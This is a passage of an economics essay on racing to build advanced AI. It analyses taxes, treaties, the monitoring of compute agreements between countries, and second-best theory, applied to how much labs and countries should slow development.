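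The available models of AI risk are closer to the steep case. In Gan's calibration, a month's delay is worth far more at racing speed than under the common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no danger until the leading firm passes a safety threshold. Both features are assumptions or follow from assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real AI. The government is probably more uncertain about the harm than about the cost. In Weitzman's analysis, this favors neither a tax nor a limit as long as the two uncertainties are unrelated, because a mistaken estimate of the harm makes both equally wrong.

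A limit has another advantage over a tax when an industry has more than one equilibrium. In *How to Fix a Coordination Failure*, Sturm (2023) discusses industrial policy for industries that may fail to grow because each firm waits for others. He notes that ordinary Pigouvian policies correct small decisions but don't remove the risk that everybody settles on the worse outcome. AI companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model could face the same problem at intermediate levels of danger. A tax that gives a company the right incentives while its rivals hold back may not be enough to make it slow down if they race, whereas an enforced limit rules out the race directly.

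### The AI taxes under discussion

Faivre and Cen survey American efforts to tax AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that accounts for data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen describe these measures as ways to share AI's gains or cover its local costs, and none of them derives its rate from a planner's optimal speed of development or level of catastrophic risk.

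In a similar calculation, *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) derives formulas for the best path of a temporary tax on new technologies that displace workers. The tax slows adoption while people move to other jobs. Economists can estimate such a model from data on wages and job changes, but they have no such data for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Faivre and Cen suggest that a government that can't estimate the harm precisely could still tax AI, deliberately setting the rate low. The four-actor example supports this, because the first reductions in speed are worth the most. A tax of 1 on all four actors, a quarter of the correct rate, closes 44 percent of the gap. This assumes the tax covers everyone and nothing else distorts the market. If companies have market power, for instance, even a small tax can do harm.

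Even a low tax rate could pay for much more oversight. For the 2026 fiscal year, the U.S. Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. Tax bills also have a procedural advantage. They can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

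## The optimum as the aim of an international agreement

No authority can tax both the United States and China, so they can slow down together only if they agree to do so and keep agreeing. Negotiators could in principle write the planner's optimum into a treaty. In the four-actor example, the treaty would hold everyone to a speed of 6, and everyone would get 18 points instead of 10. But each actor would do even better by staying outside the treaty while the others slowed down, so the treaty would not last.

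### Treaties without an enforcer

Economists first studied this problem for pollution and fisheries. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* traces it to sovereignty. Countries can refuse to join a treaty, and nobody can reliably force members to comply. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett also requires such a treaty to be collectively rational and fair.

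In *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, Finus (2008) describes the standard way to determine how many countries a treaty can keep as members. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the actions that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

In the four-actor example, each unit of a member's speed lowers every other member's score by 1⅓ points, as in the tax calculation. Each member therefore slows down by 1⅓ units for every other member. Actors outside the agreement stay at a speed of 10.

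| Members | Speed of each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 8⅔ | 10.9 | 13.6 | 48.9 |
| 3 | 7⅓ | 13.6 | 20.7 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | – | 72 |

An actor that leaves a four-actor treaty gets 20.7 points instead of 18, because the remaining three speed up only to 7⅓. So the full treaty is unstable. A member of a three-actor treaty gets 13.6 points whether it stays or leaves, and the fourth actor would lose 2.7 points by joining. A three-actor treaty is therefore stable, but only barely, and it achieves two-thirds of the gain from full cooperation. If membership brought any added burden, such as inspections, only two actors would stay, and they would achieve 28 percent of that gain. Each actor would prefer to be the one that stays out, and the theory doesn't determine which one does.

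The two-thirds figure is high because there are only four actors. In this game a treaty never holds more than three members, however many actors there are and however much harm speed does. With ten actors, three members would achieve only 12 percent of the possible gain. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two different models and similarly found that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett thinks most environmental treaties have failed, and counts the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, among a few successes.

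These results assume that countries decide once whether to join a single treaty open to all, and that a country that leaves expects the others to go on cooperating. Finus adds that almost all such models treat a government as a benevolent dictator, so they have no global planner but still have one inside each country. The models also assume that members do what they promised, and cover only whether countries join.

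Getting countries to join a treaty is less of a problem for AI because only a few countries lead in it. In the example, a treaty between two actors is stable, which would be enough if the United States and China were the only countries that mattered. The assumption that members keep their promises is much harder to accept, because a country can hide the training of a model more easily than it can hide a fishing fleet.

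### Threats and trade penalties

Full cooperation becomes stable if each country expects the whole treaty to collapse if it leaves. In the four-actor example, a country that left would then get 10 points instead of 18. Finus explains that economists who define stability by the "core", a concept from cooperative game theory, assume this kind of reaction. In one version, the remaining countries stop cooperating when a group leaves. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) discusses both the core and the more pessimistic concept that Barrett uses.

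The threat is not very credible in the example, because the other three actors would hurt themselves by punishing one that leaves. They get 13.6 points each if they keep cooperating and only 10 if they race. Finus also doubts that the core can explain why countries cooperate so little in practice. He questions whether economists need repeated reminders that full cooperation is the benchmark, when the dispute is about what prevents it.

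Repeated play makes the threat more plausible. Suppose the four actors receive their payoffs every year, and all of them race forever once anyone cheats. An actor that goes back to 10 while the others are still at 6 gets 26 points in the first year and 10 in every later year, compared with 18 every year if it complies. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the actor values next year's points at least half as much as this year's. But once someone has cheated, all four would gain by forgiving the cheater and returning to 6, and an actor that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Barrett's second model from 1994 excludes threats that countries would later renegotiate away, which is one reason its results are so modest.

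A treaty can also penalize non-members. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. If every member of the four-actor treaty imposed a tariff that reduced an outsider's score by 1 point, an actor that left would face three tariffs and get 17.7 points, compared with 18 for staying. All four would then stay. Barrett notes that such sanctions can turn joining into a coordination game, in which each country wants to be a member if enough others are.

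In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In his model of 15 world regions, no treaty with substantial cuts in emissions was stable without penalties, but small tariffs could keep a large club stable. A threat of tariffs is more credible than a threat to resume polluting, because a large importer can gain from a small tariff at its foreign suppliers' expense. The tariffs worked much less well when the club's carbon price was high, because leaving then saved a country more.

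A tariff of a few percent would hardly deter a government that expected a lead in AI to bring military superiority or much faster growth. Members of a club could instead deny outsiders advanced chips, but this only works if the members control the supply. Penalizing one of the two largest economies is also expensive for everyone. Clubs therefore seem better suited to bringing in smaller countries after the United States and China have agreed than to getting those two to agree.

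### Many optima and one negotiation

The same game can have many optima, depending on how much weight the planner gives each actor. The optimum looks unique when every actor counts equally. Each optimum is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, but they divide the gains differently.

Actors would refuse to sign an efficient treaty that left them worse off than the race. For example, a planner who triples one actor's weight holds the other three to a speed of 3.3. The favoured actor then gets 35.8 points and the other three get 7.3 each, less than the 10 they would each get in the race.

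Climate economists faced this choice when they divided the world into rich and poor regions. An extra dollar adds more wellbeing for a poor person than for a rich one, so a planner who weighs everyone equally wants to move a large part of the world's income to poor countries. Modellers who wanted advice on emissions but not a plan for redistributing income used Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, which weight each region by the inverse of the wellbeing its people get from another dollar. With log utility, someone who consumes $40,000 a year then counts 20 times as much as someone who consumes $2,000. An extra dollar is then worth the same to the planner everywhere, so the planner has no reason to redistribute.

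Critics, including the economist Elizabeth Stanton, object that Negishi weights build today's inequality into the optimum. The same would happen in a model of an AI treaty if the weights were chosen to preserve the current leader's advantage. The leader might accept the resulting optimum, but it couldn't be used to argue that the leader deserves its share, because the modeler put that share in at the start.

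Negotiators start from what each party would get without an agreement. Suppose one actor is ahead and would get 16 points in a race, while the other three would get 8 each. The total is still 40, and a treaty that holds everyone to 6 raises it to 72. If the parties can pay each other and split the 32-point gain equally, the leader gets 24 points and the others get 16 each. A planner who cared about equality would give each actor 18. The leader would also gain from that division, but it can hold out for more. Every actor therefore has a reason to get ahead before the talks begin, which could speed up the race the treaty is supposed to slow.

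Barrett considers dividing the gains easier than enforcing the treaty. If cooperation produces a gain, side payments can make every country better off than it would be without a treaty. But payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can sustain, because a country can break a promise to pay just as it can break a promise to cut pollution.

### When restraint pays for two countries

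In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine whether two countries could restrain themselves without an enforcer. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one-half.

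If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and each country only needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

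Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 20 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, a gain of 0.3 × 80 = 24. The countries race if the shared loss from accelerating is 20, but they could agree not to if it is 30.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They can agree on the baseline and threaten to accelerate permanently if either cheats. If interim profits don't depend on the pace, restraint requires the shared cost to exceed 24 times the probability that AGI arrives in the current round. With a cost of 20, restraint is possible as long as that probability is below 83 percent. A cheater benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, so faster detection makes restraint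 easier.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know the danger and agree about it, but in practice governments act on the danger they perceive. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a state may want a moratorium out of self-interest if it thinks the harm from losing control of superintelligence would outweigh the gain from winning the race. According to the paper, this perceived harm has grown since 2023, but the major powers still expect to gain from racing. The paper also accepts that mistrust could prevent a moratorium that both sides wanted.

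### Gan's agreement clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of detecting cheating and the time available to respond to it. In the paper, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause capability research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower reaches the leader's frozen level. Gan calls the time the follower needs to catch up the "response window".

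At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, twice the original lead. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the follower has less to copy as it catches up. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster.

Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1 point if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer from its rival gets 3.2 points, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Monitoring uncovers a secret program at a rate of m findings a month, so the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in the race. Breaking out stops being worthwhile when

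m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1))/w, or about 0.383/w.

This requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheating country in time, so an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted more security would have to pay for more monitoring.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month takes 27m points from each country. Cooperation gains each country only 1.5 points over the race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months long, and it shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

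| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Findings a month needed | Payoff from complying, after monitoring (race = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The visible gap between the two countries is the same in every row. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

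Finus observed in 2008 that economists had separate models for whether countries join a treaty and for whether they comply. Gan combines the two questions in one game for two countries, and shows how the terms of the agreement change its lifespan:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
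| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Both countries then have less to gain from cheating and are more willing to pay for inspectors. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause, when a secret program would no longer have time to catch up. The table also implies that limits on chips could matter as much as limits on research. If computing power stopped growing, the window would be longer than 12 months and would no longer shrink.

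The planner would choose a longer pause. Gan calculates that the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a 12-month pause, 7 percent after 24 months, 2.3 percent after 36 and 1.5 percent after 48. With a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, which Gan uses elsewhere, the planner would choose the 36-month pause from these four. The two countries would stop supporting the pause a little after 18 months. Gan assumes here that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its development safely. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

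The month depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that even a temporary loss of the lead is decisive. In his calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, but the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

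More danger doesn't always make the agreement easier to sustain. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even if it catches the follower cheating, because restarting the race would be so dangerous. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it. After about six months of safety research, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible, but the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much safer race, cooperation is worth too little to justify the monitoring, and the agreement becomes unsustainable almost immediately.

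### What the proposed treaties limit

None of the treaty proposals that Gan and other researchers discussed in 2026 names an optimal level of catastrophic risk as its aim. In Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. As Gan describes it, both countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The five-year pause is far longer than Gan's example supports, so it would need cheaper monitoring, matched safety research or some other help.

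The AI Futures Project comes closer to naming a risk level in a separate proposal for regulating companies. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it. The group expects this to reduce the total risk from 75 to about 40 percent, but it does not claim that 40 percent is the right amount. Jones's planner, at γ = 2 and without longer lives, accepts only 4.9 percent. A risk cap in one country is also no substitute for a treaty, since in Gan's simulations a monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises global risk if the follower keeps racing.

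Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system and asks when the parties should raise it. He considers letting a council of experts estimate the probability of human extinction or another catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. This would come close to using the planner's calculation. But he notes that governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, and that some would tolerate more risk than others, so they might refuse to join an agreement that let the council decide.

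Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement. He leaves the conditions for relaxing the limit to a new organisation, which would propose them during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Finke included this exit mainly in case a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

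*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The treaty would restrict chips and research, because better algorithms can make up for a limit on computing power. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance or discourage cheating, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, AI systems that review code, and international search warrants. Some are not ready for use.

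Scher's evidence suggests that monitoring would be difficult but not hopeless. About half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight advanced chips provide, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and large experiments are easier to detect. The people who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Nobody has estimated what monitoring them would cost, although the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power are the two inputs that affect Gan's date the most.

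Governments have good reasons to limit things that inspectors can measure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of warships and their guns, which other countries could measure, and left each government to judge how much safer this made the world. The Paris Agreement does target an outcome, keeping global warming well below 2°C, but each country sets its own contribution. According to Finke, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. A shared goal for AI risk would be weaker still, because nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe the way they measure global temperature.

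A limit on computing power avoids that measurement, but it doesn't hold risk constant. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI systems under a fixed limit, so the danger could grow even if every country complied. To hold the risk at a planner's chosen level, the parties would have to adjust the limit repeatedly, using a relation between computing power and risk that nobody has established. Under Finke's proposal, the parties would instead negotiate the conditions for raising the limit. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end, whatever the risk was by then.

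## Second-best theory and steps toward the optimum that make things worse

If no treaty or tax can bind every actor, getting only some of them to do what the planner would choose can make things worse. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when something keeps one part of an economy from its first-best level, moving the other parts to theirs can lower total welfare. A lab that slows to the planner's speed while its rival keeps racing may therefore reduce the danger or increase it.

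### The theorem and its limits

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls that while reading about customs unions he noticed many economists were finding the same result in different settings. Lancaster worked out a general proof that afternoon.

An economy produces n goods in amounts x₁ to xₙ. Total welfare is F(x₁, …, xₙ), and technology and resources limit the planner to combinations for which Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Fᵢ is the welfare from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ is the amount of resources it uses up. At the first-best optimum,

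Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i.

This means that people value another unit of good i, measured in units of good n, at exactly what it costs the economy to make. Now suppose a monopolist sells good 1 at k times its cost, and the planner can't change this. The planner then faces a second constraint, F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, where k is not 1. The best amount of each good now satisfies

Fᵢ = λΦᵢ + μ(Qᵢ − kRᵢ).

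The multipliers λ and μ measure how much welfare would change if the resource limit or the monopoly constraint, respectively, were slightly looser. Qᵢ is the effect of a little more of good i on the ratio F₁/Fₙ, and Rᵢ is its effect on Φ₁/Φₙ. If there were no monopoly, μ would be zero, and dividing the equation for good i by the one for good n would give the first-best condition. Because the monopoly keeps the last term in the equation, the first-best condition is generally no longer the right rule for the other goods either.

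Qᵢ depends on how an extra unit of good i changes the value of goods 1 and n. The general theory doesn't determine whether these cross terms are positive or negative.

The cross term is easier to see with two labs. Let x and y be the amounts by which they slow down, and let x* and y* be the planner's choices. If the second lab's slowdown is stuck at y, the best slowdown for the first lab is, near the optimum, approximately

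x = x* − (W_xy/W_xx)(y − y*).

W is total welfare, and W_xx is negative because welfare peaks at the optimum. The cross term W_xy measures how the second lab's slowdown changes the value of the first lab's. If slowing down is worth more when the other lab does it too, the two slowdowns are complements and W_xy is positive. In that case, if the second lab slows down less than the planner would choose, the first lab should too. If the slowdowns are substitutes, the first lab should slow down more than the planner would choose, and if W_xy is zero, it should keep to the planner's choice.

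In an example from the 1956 article, a small country imports two goods and can't change its tariff on the first. Lipsey explains that the best tariff on the second is higher than the fixed one if people use the second import together with domestic goods. It is lower, but still positive, if the second import is a substitute for both other goods. If people use the two imports together, the best policy is to subsidize the second.

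The theorem shows that no general rule guarantees that partial steps help, not that they usually do harm. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example in which consumers buy three equally important goods, one of which carries a 10 percent tax that nobody can remove. The best tax on a second good is 4.6 percent, because taxing that good makes people less inclined to buy it in place of the first. Abolishing a tax on the second good lowers welfare if the tax was below 9.6 percent and raises it if the tax was higher.

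### Buchanan's monopolist

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan applied this reasoning to Pigouvian taxes. A monopolist keeps its price high by selling less than a competitive industry would. If its product causes pollution, the monopolist may already produce less than the planner would choose, and a tax equal to the damage makes it produce even less.

Suppose buyers will pay 12 − q per unit when q units are for sale. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 3 in damage, so the planner would stop at 7 units, where the price of 5 equals the two combined. Competing firms ignore the damage and sell 10 units. A monopolist sells only 5, since selling more would lower the price of every unit.

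| | Units sold | Welfare | Units sold with a tax of 3 | Welfare with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 10 | 20 | 7 | 24.5 |
| Monopolist | 5 | 22.5 | 3.5 | 18.4 |

The tax moves the competing firms to the optimum but moves the monopolist further from it. The right policy for this monopolist is a subsidy of 4 per unit. If each unit caused 8 of damage, the planner would want only 2 units, and the right policy would be a tax of 6 per unit. In each case the government must subtract the effect of the monopoly from the damage.

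An AI company with market power could likewise be selling too few services, so a tax on its output could do harm even if those services carried some danger. The same company might be developing new systems too fast, since restricting sales doesn't slow research. The monopoly argument therefore weakens the case for taxing AI companies' sales more than it weakens the case for limiting how fast they advance.

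### A careful lab and a careless rival

Slowing down to do extra safety work can let a more dangerous developer take the lead, which can cancel the benefit of that work. Suppose two labs are racing to build a very advanced AI system, and the risk of disaster depends only on which lab finishes first. The careful lab has an 80 percent chance of winning, and its system would carry a 10 percent risk. Its rival's system would carry a 30 percent risk. The total risk is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 percent.

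Suppose the planner, after weighing benefits and dangers, would slow both labs down by one unit. If the careful lab slows down by s, it has more time for safety work, and its risk falls to 10 − 6s percent. But its chance of finishing first falls to 0.8 − 0.2s². If the rival doesn't slow down at all, the total risk in percent is

(0.8 − 0.2s²)(10 − 6s) + (0.2 + 0.2s²) × 30 = 14 − 4.8s + 4s² + 1.2s³.

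| Slowdown of the careful lab | Its risk if it finishes first | Its chance of finishing first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 14.0% |
| 0.25 | 8.5% | 79% | 13.1% |
| 0.49 (second best) | 7.1% | 75% | 12.7% |
| 0.75 | 5.5% | 69% | 13.2% |
| 1 (first-best speed) | 4% | 60% | 14.4% |
| 1, and the rival also slows by 1 | 4% | 80% | 5.6% |

If the careful lab slows down alone, it does the most good by slowing about half as much as the planner would want. If it slows all the way to its first-best speed, the total risk is higher than if it had not slowed down, because its own contribution falls from 8 points to 2.4 but its rival's rises from 6 points to 12. When both labs slow down, the risk if the rival wins falls from 30 to 12 percent and the careful lab is again 80 percent likely to win, so the total risk falls to 5.6 percent.

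Any slowdown of up to 0.94 units is better than none, partly because the example assumes that a slight delay barely reduces the chance of winning. If the chance instead fell in a straight line to the same 60 percent, the best slowdown would be a third of a unit and would lower the total risk by only 0.1 points. The danger of slowing down too much depends on the assumed numbers, which nobody has measured for real labs.

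### Restraint that helps

In Gan's model of three racing labs, restraint by one lab lowers the risk of catastrophe. If one lab cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 percent to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. A milder cut, to 10 percent, lowers the risk to 68 percent, which is 30 percent of the reduction if all three labs were held to that limit.

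Most of the gain comes from the lab that slows down. Even if its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall to about 61 percent. In Gan's model, the labs are equally careful, and every lab completes its own system and can cause a catastrophe along the way. The dangers therefore add up, and a lab that holds back removes most of its own share. In the careful-and-careless example, only the winner's system is dangerous, so when the careful lab holds back, it also makes the more dangerous system more likely to win.

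Gan's rivals would not always slow down in response to restraint. When one lab holds back slightly, each of the others becomes more likely to win the prize. With three labs in the race, this brings a rival closer to an even chance, where a small head start changes the odds most. But the rival also has more to lose, so the same improvement in its odds is worth proportionally less. Near a level race, this second effect is strong enough to make rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each of the N labs would have without it. That is three times for three labs and eight times for four. If the prize is worth less, the rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

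Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times that value, so rivals react to a large slowdown but not to a very small one. One lab's restraint can still lower total risk when rivals speed up, as long as they add less danger than that lab removes.

### Safety measures that labs partly offset

Labs may respond to a safety measure by racing faster. Gan calculates what happens if every lab has to put more than the usual 5 percent of its computing power into safety research:

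| Safety share for every lab | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk with a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research makes the race less dangerous, so labs gain less by delaying and choose to go faster. The measure still lowers the risk by more than 21 percentage points, but with the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

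Gan also examines what happens if safety research becomes more productive but its share stays at 5 percent. If it produced knowledge 25 percent faster and labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. In the higher-productivity cases he tabulates, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

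By these calculations, the risk in Gan's race would stay above 50 percent even if the White House Accord's audits led every lab to increase its safety share fivefold, which the Accord doesn't require. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

The offset may be too large in the case with a 25 percent safety share. Labs there use all their remaining computing power for capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. A real company that needs this revenue would have less room to speed up. The offset may also be too small, because the model fixes each lab's safety share. A real company could meet an audit's minimum and then cut safety work it would otherwise have done voluntarily.

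### Pacing rules that raise global risk

A rule that makes domestic AI development safer can increase global risk if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader at full speed. He compares several rules that the leader could impose on its own industry:

- A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the hazard below a fixed level, and moves the freed computing power to safety research.
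- An R&D-model lag makes researchers use AI systems from a fixed number of months earlier to help build new ones.
- A compute floor fixes the shares of computing power for capability research and safety throughout the takeoff, and gives the rest to customers.

Considered without the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, both raise the global risk:

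| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends all danger | Part of it from the follower | Global risk if the follower stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Compute floor, 5% research and 25% safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Compute floor, 0.85% research and 25% safety | 67% | 64 points | 67% |

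The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when AI systems are already very capable and each month is dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two dangerous programs run at once. Under the assumption in the second column, the danger would have ended earlier if the leader had finished sooner. A compute floor spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, so the leader spends less time at the most dangerous stage.

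Part of the compute floor's success comes from extra safety research. If the leader raises its safety share to 25 percent and keeps racing at full speed, global risk falls from 80 to 57 percent. Slower research lowers it further, to 41 percent, but slowing too much raises it again. If the leader uses only 0.85 percent of its computing power for research, it barely stays ahead, and the follower's program causes almost all of the risk.

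Gan also finds the best constant pace for a leader that keeps its usual 5 percent safety share and must stay ahead. At that pace, the leader puts 2.5 percent of its computing power into research, about 40 times as much as under the common rule for domestic labs, and the global risk is 57 percent. If the leader kept to the common rule's pace, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. As in the careful-and-careless example, the best pace for one actor is slower than racing but faster than the pace all the actors would choose together.

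The reversal depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the follower's. If the follower remains dangerous until it also finishes, the ceiling leaves the risk at about 99 percent and the lag lowers it slightly. The case against late slowdowns is therefore much weaker for someone who doubts that the first country could make the follower's AI safe.

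### Information that makes racing more likely

Openness about what rivals are doing is a common proposal for slowing a race, but it can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that suspect their rivals might never stop, whatever happens. A firm that would respond to a rival's restraint has two ways to avoid disaster. Both firms can stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other notices and follows.

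Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive because the rival can respond sooner. But it also gives a firm a reason to keep racing past the agreed date and stop only after it sees the other firm stop, since waiting is less risky when it would find out sooner. If both firms reason this way, neither can count on the other to stop on the agreed date.

In their numerical example, racing carries a 63 percent risk of disaster in each period. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, there is an equilibrium in which both rational firms stop immediately. Faster detection removes this equilibrium, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about 0.56 periods. When detection takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium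 ends in disaster.

In the example, this happens only in a narrow range of beliefs. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, each firm must think its rival has roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance of being rational. With more trust than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the other equilibrium disappears. The racing equilibrium also exists at the slower detection speeds, so the restraint that transparency rules out was never certain. Two companies that already trust each other would have little reason to avoid transparency on these grounds.

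*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Risk can also rise here when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this race is static, so teams can't observe restraint and respond to it over time. They show that faster news about restraint can help once detection is fast enough. An evaluator's report that a company has slowed down may therefore have a different effect from a report on how capable its newest system is.

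### When partial steps are safe

In 1965, the economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out that the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold when parts of an economy are separable. If what happens in one market doesn't affect the costs or benefits of a decision in another, the cross terms are zero, and the first-best rule remains right for every market that can follow it.

The four-actor example is separable in this way, because a unit of speed does the same harm however fast the others go. If one actor slows from 10 to 6 while the other three keep racing, total welfare rises from 40 to 48, a quarter of the possible gain. Each further actor that slows down adds another 8 points. No step toward the optimum can lower total welfare here, but the first actor to slow down loses 8 points, while the other three share a gain of 16.

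Lipsey accepts the logic of this reply but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of separability in real economies. AI labs are unlikely to be such a case, because they copy each other's ideas, compete for the same customers and share the risk of a catastrophe.

Partial steps can still be safe without separability. In the version of the four-actor example where each unit of speed does more harm the faster the others go, the planner would set every actor's speed at about 7.1. If three of them stay at 10, the best speed for the fourth is about 6.4. The slowdowns are substitutes, so an actor acting alone for the common good should slow down more than it would under the planner's optimum. Slowing only to 7.1 would still help.

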